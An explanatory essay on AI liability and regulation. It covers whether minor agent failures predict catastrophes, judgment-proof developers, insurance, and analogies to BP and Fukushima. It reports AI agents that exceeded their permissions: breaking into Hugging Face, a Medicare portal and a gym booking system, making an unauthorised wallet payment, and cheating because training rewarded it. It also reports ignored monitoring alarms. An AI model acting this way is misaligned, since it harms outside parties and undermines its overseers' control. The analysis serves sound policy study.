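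| Employer-style liability, if courts accept it for AI | The lawyer or law firm | Whoever counts as the agent's employer | The attacker |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Not covered | A developer without reasonable safeguards, and possibly the operator | Not covered unless the attack involves hacking |
| White House framework | Ordinary law applies | Ordinary law applies | The attacker, and possibly a careless developer on the narrow reading |
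| ARCH Act | Ordinary law applies | Ordinary law applies, unless the attack significantly disrupts critical infrastructure | The developer, even if it was careful, as well as the attacker under ordinary law |

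## Whether small failures reveal the risk of large ones

A developer that has to pay $2 million because its agent hacked a clinic's computers will try to stop its agents from hacking. This also makes a catastrophe less likely only if the two harms have a common cause. If the agent hacked the clinic because it ignores limits, it might one day attack a power grid for the same reason, and one repair could prevent both kinds of attack. But if the greatest danger is that a model will obey a murderer who asks for help with a pathogen, that repair would not reduce it.

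All three positions on severity depend partly on this question. If small and large harms share causes, ordinary lawsuits also reduce catastrophic risk, which supports using one set of rules for both. Shared causes would also make a liability shield for catastrophes less dangerous, because developers would still pay for their smaller failures. Gabriel Weil's plan also depends on shared causes, since he would charge developers for catastrophic risk in suits over smaller harms. If the causes are separate, the largest risks probably need their own rules.

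### The incidents of 2026

The best evidence so far comes from AI agents that broke into other people's computers in 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safeguards reduced. Hundreds of agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

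Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July. Accounts of how OpenAI found out differ, but in both, Hugging Face noticed first. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) credits an internal alert on 19 July. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), however, an OpenAI security engineer told a conference that staff hadn't realised what had happened until Hugging Face announced the hack.

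A month earlier, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending had hacked a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. It retrieved non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the break-in to 19 June. OpenAI recorded it internally by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it a day and a half later.

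OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June and that the company found or disclosed them months later. In one case, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded malicious software to a public code repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The Inquirer reports that one contractor, Irregular, made the configuration mistake in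 three of the Anthropic tests and in a test of a Meta model that also hacked a company.

The agent that allegedly hacked an Australian gym's booking system did much less damage. According to Information Age, it removed a customer from the waiting list, then told its user, known as Andrew, that it couldn't put the customer back. Andrew reported the flaw to the company that makes the booking software. Some readers doubt his story because his employer sells AI products.

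The worst losses in the table are rough guesses at what similar behaviour could do to a more important target.

| Incident | Actual loss | Plausible worst loss | Who found or reported it | Time to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Private code, some internal data and credentials | Tampered software that reaches thousands of companies | Hugging Face | OpenAI admitted its role five days after Hugging Face's announcement |
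| Medicare portal | Non-public files, with no known loss of patient records | Theft of millions of patients' records | OpenAI | 83 days to tell the agency, and about two weeks more to tell the public |
| OpenAI's other published cases | Mostly unauthorised access, plus small losses such as the wallet payment | Large thefts or damage to essential systems | Mostly OpenAI | Often months |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Break-ins at outside organisations and one malicious upload | Malicious code that spreads through programmers' computers | Anthropic reported them | Disclosed between 30 July and 9 September |
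| Gym booking | One customer's place on a waiting list | A patient removed from a surgical waiting list | The user | News coverage on 10 August |

The first of these worst cases could realistically do billions of dollars of damage. In 2017 attackers hid malicious code, later called NotPetya, in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it did about $10 billion of damage worldwide.

### Lawsuits and official action

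The official response has been much larger than the losses. In August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over what his office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) calls a "complete lack of oversight". A coalition of attorneys general told OpenAI that its failures posed an "imminent risk of substantial harm" to their states, in the words of the Iowa Attorney General.

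On 29 September a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court order to prevent another attack. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab faces.

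The state wants an injunction, fines of $2,500 per violation, and for the company to give up its gains from the alleged misconduct. The total fine would depend on how a court counted violations, and would not measure how dangerous the agents were. It would be $200,000 if the court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation, and $2.5 billion if it counted a million people who had each read a misleading statement.

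Neither plaintiff is a hacked company seeking compensation. Most victims of these incidents, like the customer who lost a place on a gym waiting list, lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. That makes it harder to rely on ordinary damages suits to reveal catastrophic risk.

*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the late disclosure. His government set up a taskforce and a review, and the breach has strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), responded to the gym case within a day, telling people to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to have a human approve the agents' actions.

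### Small accidents in other industries

Safety researchers have argued since 1931 about whether small failures reveal the risk of large ones. That year Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the American insurer Travelers, reported that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. In 1969 Frank Bird, who also worked in insurance, analysed about 1.75 million accidents at 297 companies. For every serious injury, he found ten minor ones, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses.

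Heinrich's ratio of minor to serious injuries doesn't show that preventing small accidents would prevent deaths, though many managers drew that conclusion. An office may have a thousand paper cuts for every electrocution, but safer paper wouldn't prevent any electrocutions. The ratio is also impossible to check because Heinrich's records have been lost.

In a better test in 2018, Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore, researchers at an American government safety institute, followed more than 25,000 mining establishments over 13 years. They found that a rise in less serious incidents at a site increased the probability of a later death there. The link was generally stronger for more serious incidents, though this depended on how they classified severity. A 1998 Finnish study by Antti Saloniemi and Hanna Oksanen instead found a strong negative correlation, of about −0.8, between fatal and non-fatal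 accident rates in construction. This could be because minor accidents were under-reported, or because deaths and minor injuries have different causes.

The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers and injured 180, shows that only some kinds of small failure help predict a large one. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that its industrial processes were safe. Fewer falls and cut fingers revealed little about the risk of an explosion. More relevant were eight earlier serious incidents, identified by the US Chemical Safety Board, in which the vent stack of the unit that exploded had released flammable material. A court or regulator trying to predict the explosion should have counted those releases rather than minor injuries.

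### Defamation and agents that exceed their permissions

The kind of failure alleged in Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google reveals little about the risk of catastrophic harm. If a model invents an accusation, its developer can make it check sources or refuse to discuss private individuals, but neither precaution would stop an agent from breaking into a computer. The two risks may overlap somewhat, because a model that states things it has reason to doubt might also mislead its supervisors, but ignorance explains most false statements better than deceit does.

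An agent that exceeds its permissions is more like the refinery's earlier releases of flammable material. The gym agent and the agents that attacked Hugging Face both pursued a task by doing things nobody had authorised. The larger failure at OpenAI also followed smaller ones of the same kind. In late May, a team saw agents getting unauthorised internet access. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on duty let the test continue. OpenAI later found that some of its training had rewarded agents for cheating.

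Some precautions seem to work against break-ins of every size. When OpenAI tested the model that caused the breach with the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack computer infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. The company also says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. These are a company's own findings about a failure it had just studied, so they are stronger evidence about similar break-ins than about an attack on a power grid.

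Weil's plan for punitive damages depends on the same precautions reducing the risk of both small and large harms. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he says courts should consider how much uninsurable risk a developer created, meaning the risk of harm so large that no one could collect damages for it. They should also consider how much the precautions that would prevent the smaller harm would reduce that risk. The greater the reduction, the more punitive damages he would add. If there were no reduction, adding them would serve no purpose.

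Suppose courts ignored this condition and added $100 million a year to a developer's defamation damages to charge for catastrophic risk. The developer could spend $20 million a year on a filter that stopped its model from discussing private individuals. It would save $80 million a year without changing the chance of catastrophe. If courts instead added the charge in cases about agents that exceed their permissions, the developer would have a reason to fix a failure that might grow into a catastrophe.

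Even in those cases, the developer could choose a precaution that does little to reduce the larger risk. Suppose it could prevent break-ins during tests either by spending $1 million to disconnect the test computers from the internet or by spending $50 million to train agents not to cheat. Liability for test break-ins alone would lead it to disconnect the computers. The agents would still tend to cheat when customers connected them to the internet. Courts applying Weil's condition should therefore consider which precaution the developer is likely to choose, not just which precautions exist.

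A small incident outside the laboratory may be more informative than a larger one during a test. An agent that books gym classes has to be online, so its developer can't solve the problem by disconnecting it. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI restricted internet access and began training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible. The training is more likely to help with customers' agents.

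None of this covers a person who deliberately uses a model to make a weapon, because the model may do exactly what its user asked. Smaller cases can reveal that danger only if they involve similar misuse, such as someone using a model's expert help to poison one person. Weil would need such cases in order to charge developers for the risk of a mass poisoning.

### Why developers might hide small failures

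If small failures become expensive, developers have more reason to hide them and avoid keeping records that could help plaintiffs. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the law group suing OpenAI alleges the company knew its agents were out of control before the breach. A developer could respond to the threat of such claims by investigating less, delaying disclosure or fixing only the failures that outsiders would notice. The public would then see fewer incidents, but the risk of a catastrophe would stay the same.

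Companies already have reasons to stay quiet. In 2026 OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German coding wiki, which the company did not publicly disclose until outside researchers documented them. It explained that the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The company then promised a disclosure framework and published the first six cases on 17 September (Forlini 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It kept publishing cases after the law group sued, so the threat of liability doesn't always silence a company. But outside exposure seems to have done more than goodwill to prompt the disclosures.

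Requiring disclosure is the obvious reply, but existing duties mostly do not cover these events. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that California's statute did not require a report on the Hugging Face breach because nobody was killed or injured and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that none of the American transparency laws passed so far would cover such events. The European code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the wiki edits did not clearly fit either category. Eastland reports that the Trump administration's AI task force also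 told companies in its October warning to disclose incidents "immediately", but the warning named no penalty.

The penalty for hiding an incident has to outweigh the money saved by hiding it. Suppose a developer would owe $10 million if it reported a failure, and there is a one in four chance that someone else would discover the failure if the developer hid it. Without a concealment penalty, hiding it would cost $2.5 million on average. To make reporting cheaper, the penalty would have to add more than $30 million to the $10 million owed, far above California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

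A discount for prompt reporting would reduce the incentive to hide failures. If a developer that reported its own failure owed only $5 million, a penalty of just over $10 million would be enough to deter concealment. The discount should come out of the punitive damages, not the victim's compensation. Weil's condition also limits this incentive, because a developer would owe nothing extra for mistakes unconnected to catastrophic risk. But the incentive would remain strongest for the failures that most need attention, so his plan would work badly without a disclosure duty.

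### The data that could settle the question

Public records of AI incidents are too thin to show whether small failures predict large ones. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, includes 24 incidents from public sources in its collection *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts reflect how much each company publishes more than how safe its agents are. METR adds that many public descriptions contain too little information to judge an incident properly.

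Even the simple facts of an incident can be unclear. An entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), describes a cancelled reservation, while Australia's cyber security agency describes a lost place on a waiting list. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends standard contents for incident reports and proposes that developers and deployers keep further information for investigators.

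To test for shared causes, researchers would need at least these facts about each incident:

- what the user or tester had authorised, and what the agent did instead;
- which model and safeguards the developer was using;
- how much harm occurred, and what prevented more;
- how the developer fixed the fault, and whether other kinds of failure then became less common.

They would also need to know how often agents run without failing. If one developer reports 80 failures in a billion runs and another reports 20 in 10 million, the second has fewer failures but a failure rate 25 times as high.

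With those figures, researchers could copy the mining study and see whether developers with more minor break-ins later had more serious ones. But ten frontier developers observed quarterly would produce only 40 observations a year, compared with more than 25,000 mining establishments. Catastrophes are too rare to appear in such a sample, so researchers would have to use moderately serious break-ins, such as the one at Hugging Face, and controlled experiments, such as OpenAI's comparison of the same model with and without its usual safeguards.

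## Whether damages can deter losses too large to pay

A developer that knows exactly how likely a catastrophe is may still have little financial reason to prevent it, because the developer can't lose more than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell explains that a person with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 just like one of $30,000, because either would take everything he owns.

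### Two cents on the dollar

Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets, and its system has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. The developer can lose only its $20 billion, so it expects to pay $20 million a year, or 2 percent of the harm. A precaution that halved the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year but save the developer only $10 million, so the developer wouldn't spend more than that on it.

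The developer also has too much incentive to release the system. Suppose the system earns $300 million a year and gives users another $200 million in benefits. It then does $500 million more harm than good, yet the developer still expects a profit of $280 million.

Strict liability can make the problem worse. Suppose the precaution that halves the risk costs $15 million a year. Under strict liability, taking it would save the developer only $10 million a year in expected damages, so the developer wouldn't take it. Under negligence, a developer that took the precaution would owe nothing after a disaster, so it would spend the $15 million to save the full $20 million. Shavell concludes that negligence gives companies with too few assets a stronger incentive to be careful, which weakens the case for strict liability for catastrophes.

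That advantage is small in this example. If the precaution cost $25 million, the developer would skip it under either rule, even though it would prevent $500 million of harm. The advantage also disappears if victims can't prove causation, which may happen when the missing precaution would only have halved the risk.

### Insurance, pools and regulation

Compulsory insurance makes a developer pay every year for a loss that is unlikely to happen. If an insurer could cover the whole $1 trillion and see how careful the developer was, a fair premium would be $1 billion a year, falling to $500 million once the developer took the precaution. That saving would give the developer the right incentive. But Trout estimates that no company has more than about $20 billion of commercial cover, and a policy of that size would cost about $20 million a year. If the developer remained liable for losses above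 the policy limit, its total expected cost would be $40 million a year, or 4 percent of the expected harm.

Insurance can also make companies less careful. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and weaken care when they can't. For example, a developer with $20 billion has a strong reason to prevent a $20 billion accident. If the law makes it buy a $20 billion policy at a price that doesn't depend on its safety, the accident costs it nothing extra. The requirement would make that accident more likely without helping to prevent a $1 trillion accident.

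A government could instead require companies to have enough assets to pay for the worst outcome before they run a dangerous system. Few if any developers could show that they had $1 trillion available. Shavell objects that such rules also exclude companies willing to pay the full expected cost of the risk, here $1 billion a year.

A shared pool would raise more money. Suppose ten identical developers each promise $10 billion towards any member's accident. The member that caused a disaster would lose its whole $20 billion, and the other nine would pay $90 billion. Each developer would expect to pay $20 million a year for its own accidents and $90 million for everyone else's. The pool would therefore give each developer a strong reason to inspect its rivals, but little extra reason to make its own system safe.

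Regulation doesn't depend on what a company can pay after a disaster. An agency could require the precaution even if it cost $400 million a year, because the precaution prevents $500 million of harm. The remaining risk would still cost society $500 million a year, and the developer would expect to pay only $10 million of that. To stop the developer from running systems that do more harm than good, the agency would need the power to refuse permission or to charge for the remaining risk. A charge based on expected harm doesn't require a company to own as much as it might destroy, as Shavell (2008) notes in *Liability for Accidents*.

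| Policy | Expected yearly payment that greater safety would reduce | Share of a $1 trillion loss that victims could collect |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $20 million | 2 percent |
| Liability and $20 billion of insurance, priced according to care | $40 million | 4 percent |
| Liability and $20 billion of insurance at a fixed price | $20 million | 4 percent |
| Liability and a pool of ten developers | $20 million for the developer, or $110 million for the whole pool | 11 percent |
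| Liability and a required precaution | $10 million, once the developer has taken the precaution | 2 percent |

None of these policies would come close to compensating the victims. A state that wanted to compensate them would have to pay most of the money itself.

### When regulation works better than liability

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations for choosing between the two:

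- whether companies or the government know more about the risk;
- whether the companies could pay for the harm;
- whether anyone would sue them;
- how much each system costs to run.

For most routine injuries, these considerations favour liability. A developer can see which questions about epilepsy drugs its chatbot gets wrong and test a filter within days, while an agency would struggle to write a rule for every drug. A large developer can pay damages for a fractured skull, and the injured patient has good reason to sue. Shavell cites estimates that litigation costs at least a dollar for every dollar victims receive, but those costs arise only after someone is hurt, whereas an agency has to pay its inspectors every year.

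The case for liability is weaker when routine losses are very small, because hardly anyone would sue over $31 of unwanted eggs. If an AI agent made the same mistake for a million customers, a consumer protection agency or a class action would have to replace individual suits.

For the largest catastrophes, three of the four considerations favour regulation. No developer could pay the damages. Victims might not be able to sue, because investigators may never learn whose model an attacker used. The cost of an agency is also small compared with the risk. With ten developers like the one in the example, expected harm would be $10 billion a year. Reducing that harm by 1 percent would offset an agency's annual budget of $100 million, though developers would have compliance costs too.

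Developers still understand their models better than any agency does. But a developer that saves two cents in damages for each dollar of harm it prevents has little reason to act on what it knows. An agency can narrow the gap in knowledge by making developers share their test results and justify their safeguards.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using both liability and regulation is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators will still miss some dangers. Suppose an agency approves a model, and an engineer later finds a fault that the required tests didn't cover. If the company could still lose $20 billion in court, it has some reason to fix the fault. Legal immunity for every company that complied with the rules would remove that reason.

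### Deepwater Horizon and Fukushima

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil flowed from BP's well into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. The Oil Pollution Act limited BP's liability for damages to $75 million, but set no limit on its liability for the cost of removing the oil. BP waived the damages limit. It would have lost that protection anyway, because the limit doesn't apply to gross negligence, and a federal judge found BP grossly negligent in 2014.

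By 2018 BP put its total cost from the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, including the clean-up, compensation and penalties, at about $65 billion. BP paid most of this itself, selling assets and suspending its dividend. Its two partners in the well contributed about $5 billion. Outside insurers paid little because BP mostly insured itself. Taxpayers also bore some of the cost, because BP expected to save about $10 billion in tax on the first $32 billion it set aside.

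The victims were lucky that the well belonged to a company as rich as BP. American law then required offshore operators to show that they could pay for damage, but only up to $150 million. A company with only that much could have covered about 0.2 percent of BP's bill.

Yet BP was rich enough to pay and was still grossly negligent, so a shortage of assets can't explain its carelessness. Damages deter a company only if somebody inside it takes the risk seriously, and Trout describes reasons why nobody might. Managers may expect to change jobs before a rare disaster happens, and people tend to treat very small probabilities as zero.

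After the Fukushima accident, TEPCO owed more compensation than it could pay. The total was more than ¥10 trillion, while the company's net assets a year before the accident had been about ¥2.5 trillion. TEPCO's liability had no cap, but Japanese law required only ¥120 billion of financial cover for the plant. Private insurers didn't cover earthquakes and tsunamis, so the government paid that sum under a separate agreement.

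The government financed the claims through a new public fund and took a controlling stake in TEPCO. TEPCO and the other nuclear utilities are repaying the fund over decades, largely with money from electricity customers. TEPCO's customers, its competitors and the public therefore bore much of the cost. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO about ¥13 trillion, a sum no individual could pay. An appeals court overturned the order in 2025.

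TEPCO's behaviour before the Fukushima accident fits Shavell's theory better than BP's does. In 2008 the company calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, far above its defences, but put off building stronger ones. The most it could lose was perhaps a quarter of the compensation eventually paid. But Japan also regulated its reactors, and an independent investigation for the Japanese parliament blamed the accident on collusion between TEPCO, the government and the regulators. Regulation can make up for weak liability only if the regulator is willing to overrule the company.

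### What insurers will cover

BP and TEPCO both caused losses far larger than their outside insurance covered, and AI developers could do the same. Ordinary business policies probably cover many of the AI losses so far, because they neither include nor exclude AI explicitly, and courts tend to side with the policyholder when the wording is ambiguous. Trout reports that brokers generally expect these policies to pay for most of the AI errors seen up to 2025.

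Insurers have begun to remove that ambiguity. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies since January 2026. A business whose insurer adds the broadest exclusion might not be covered if its chatbot defames someone.

Standard policies offer even less protection against catastrophe. Trout says they almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. They also limit what the insurer pays for any one mistake. If a company with a $5 million limit per claim exposes 100,000 customers' records and faces 50 lawsuits as a result, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total.

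Some insurers now sell policies specifically for AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched one backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. It pays when a system performs worse than expected, such as when a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95 percent to 85 percent. A single wrong answer isn't enough, so Air Canada might have collected nothing for the discount its chatbot invented. Policies like this suit routine failures that an insurer can measure. Coverage limits are typically in the tens of millions of dollars at most, far below the cost of a catastrophe.

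The leading developers have more cover, but not nearly enough. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* cites people familiar with OpenAI's policy who said the company had secured up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though another person said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is 1.5 percent of the $20 billion that Trout treats as the upper limit of commercial insurance.

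In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its stock market listing, Anthropic warns that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The filing also discloses that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, and that Anthropic has promised to cover some other parties' losses without any upper limit.

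Anthropic could pay much more than the developer in the example. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has $131 billion on hand, about 13 percent of a $1 trillion loss if victims could collect all of it. But Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. If it went bankrupt and its suppliers could claim that whole amount on equal terms with the victims, the victims would receive about $73 billion, or 7 percent of their loss. The suppliers' claims would probably be smaller, because they could sell the computing capacity to someone else.

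Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could also affect how careful it is. It must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Its directors can therefore justify spending more on safety than two cents, or 13 cents, for each dollar of harm they prevent. But the duty sets no specific amount, and injured strangers generally can't sue to enforce it.

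### When insurers make companies safer

An insurer can improve safety by inspecting companies, charging careful ones less, paying for research or refusing to cover the worst risks. But a company with insurance has less to lose from an accident. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh that effect, and Trout's paper tries to work out when they do.

The oil industry provides good evidence that damages can sometimes deter losses too large to pay. The economist Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to arrange financial cover, which made it harder for them to escape environmental costs through bankruptcy. Small producers did much less environmental damage after the rule took effect. They also produced less, and most of that production moved to larger companies with better records, so part of the improvement came from replacing risky producers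 rather than making them more careful.

Insurers have also failed as regulators. Critics cited by Trout describe insurers that charged too little to win customers, or that encouraged companies to comply only superficially and to hide information that might help plaintiffs. Insurers are more likely to simply charge a high price or exclude a risk when they can't see how careful a company is, have no past losses to study, or face a danger that changes quickly. AI catastrophes present all three problems, and most insurers currently exclude the largest of them.

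Trout nevertheless thinks insurance could make frontier AI safer, though mainly for reasons other than developers' inability to pay. He finds that giants such as Google and Microsoft could almost certainly survive a $20 billion liability. In 2025 he thought Anthropic might not, but its finances have changed enormously since then. He expects insurers to help more by restraining overconfident founders, easing the race for customers and funding safety research that no single company wants to pay for. Car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles and publishes ratings.

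The $20 billion test suits Trout's purpose because insurance can't help much with a loss that insurers can't cover. But it doesn't show that the richest developers could pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe. Trout puts the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, so one such catastrophe could use up almost all the money they hold beyond what they expect to owe.

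Trout also argues that insurers are better than technology companies at planning for rare disasters, partly because regulators test whether insurers could survive them. European rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to have a 99.5 percent chance of surviving a year's losses, which means failing no more than once in 200 years. But the disaster in the example has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, so on its own it would not require an insurer to hold any capital to meet the European standard.

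### Small firms and ordinary losses

A company can be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owes, even when the harm it causes is far from catastrophic. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2026) describes young companies that use AI to give legal help to people who can't afford a lawyer. Such a firm can serve thousands of people cheaply, so one systematic error can cost its users far more than the firm is worth.

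Suppose a firm with $2 million in assets updates its system, and the new version gives the wrong deadline for filing a certain kind of claim. Two thousand users file too late, and each loses a claim worth $5,000. Nobody is physically hurt and each loss is routine, but the losses total $10 million, and the firm can pay only a fifth of that.

The firm also has too little reason to prevent the error. If the chance of such an error is 2 percent a year, tests that cost $60,000 a year and halved that chance would save users $100,000 a year on average. They would save the firm only $20,000, so it wouldn't run them. If the law required the firm to carry $10 million of insurance, a fair premium would be $200,000 a year, or $100,000 with the tests. The firm would then gain $40,000 a year by running them.

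Insurance is more likely to work here than for a pandemic or an attack on a power grid. An insurer can test the system on thousands of legal questions with known answers after every update and base the premium on the results. Amir and colleagues propose a similar approach, in which premiums and deductibles depend on how well the service performs. Trout's point that customers can leave a bad product is weaker here, because people who turn to an AI system when they can't afford a lawyer may not discover that its advice was wrong until they have lost their case.

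The premium will reflect those losses only if users can recover them. Many AI legal services call their advice "legal information" and disclaim liability in their terms of service. If courts enforce those terms, the insurer will have few claims to pay, the premium will be low, and the firm will again have little reason to check its deadlines.
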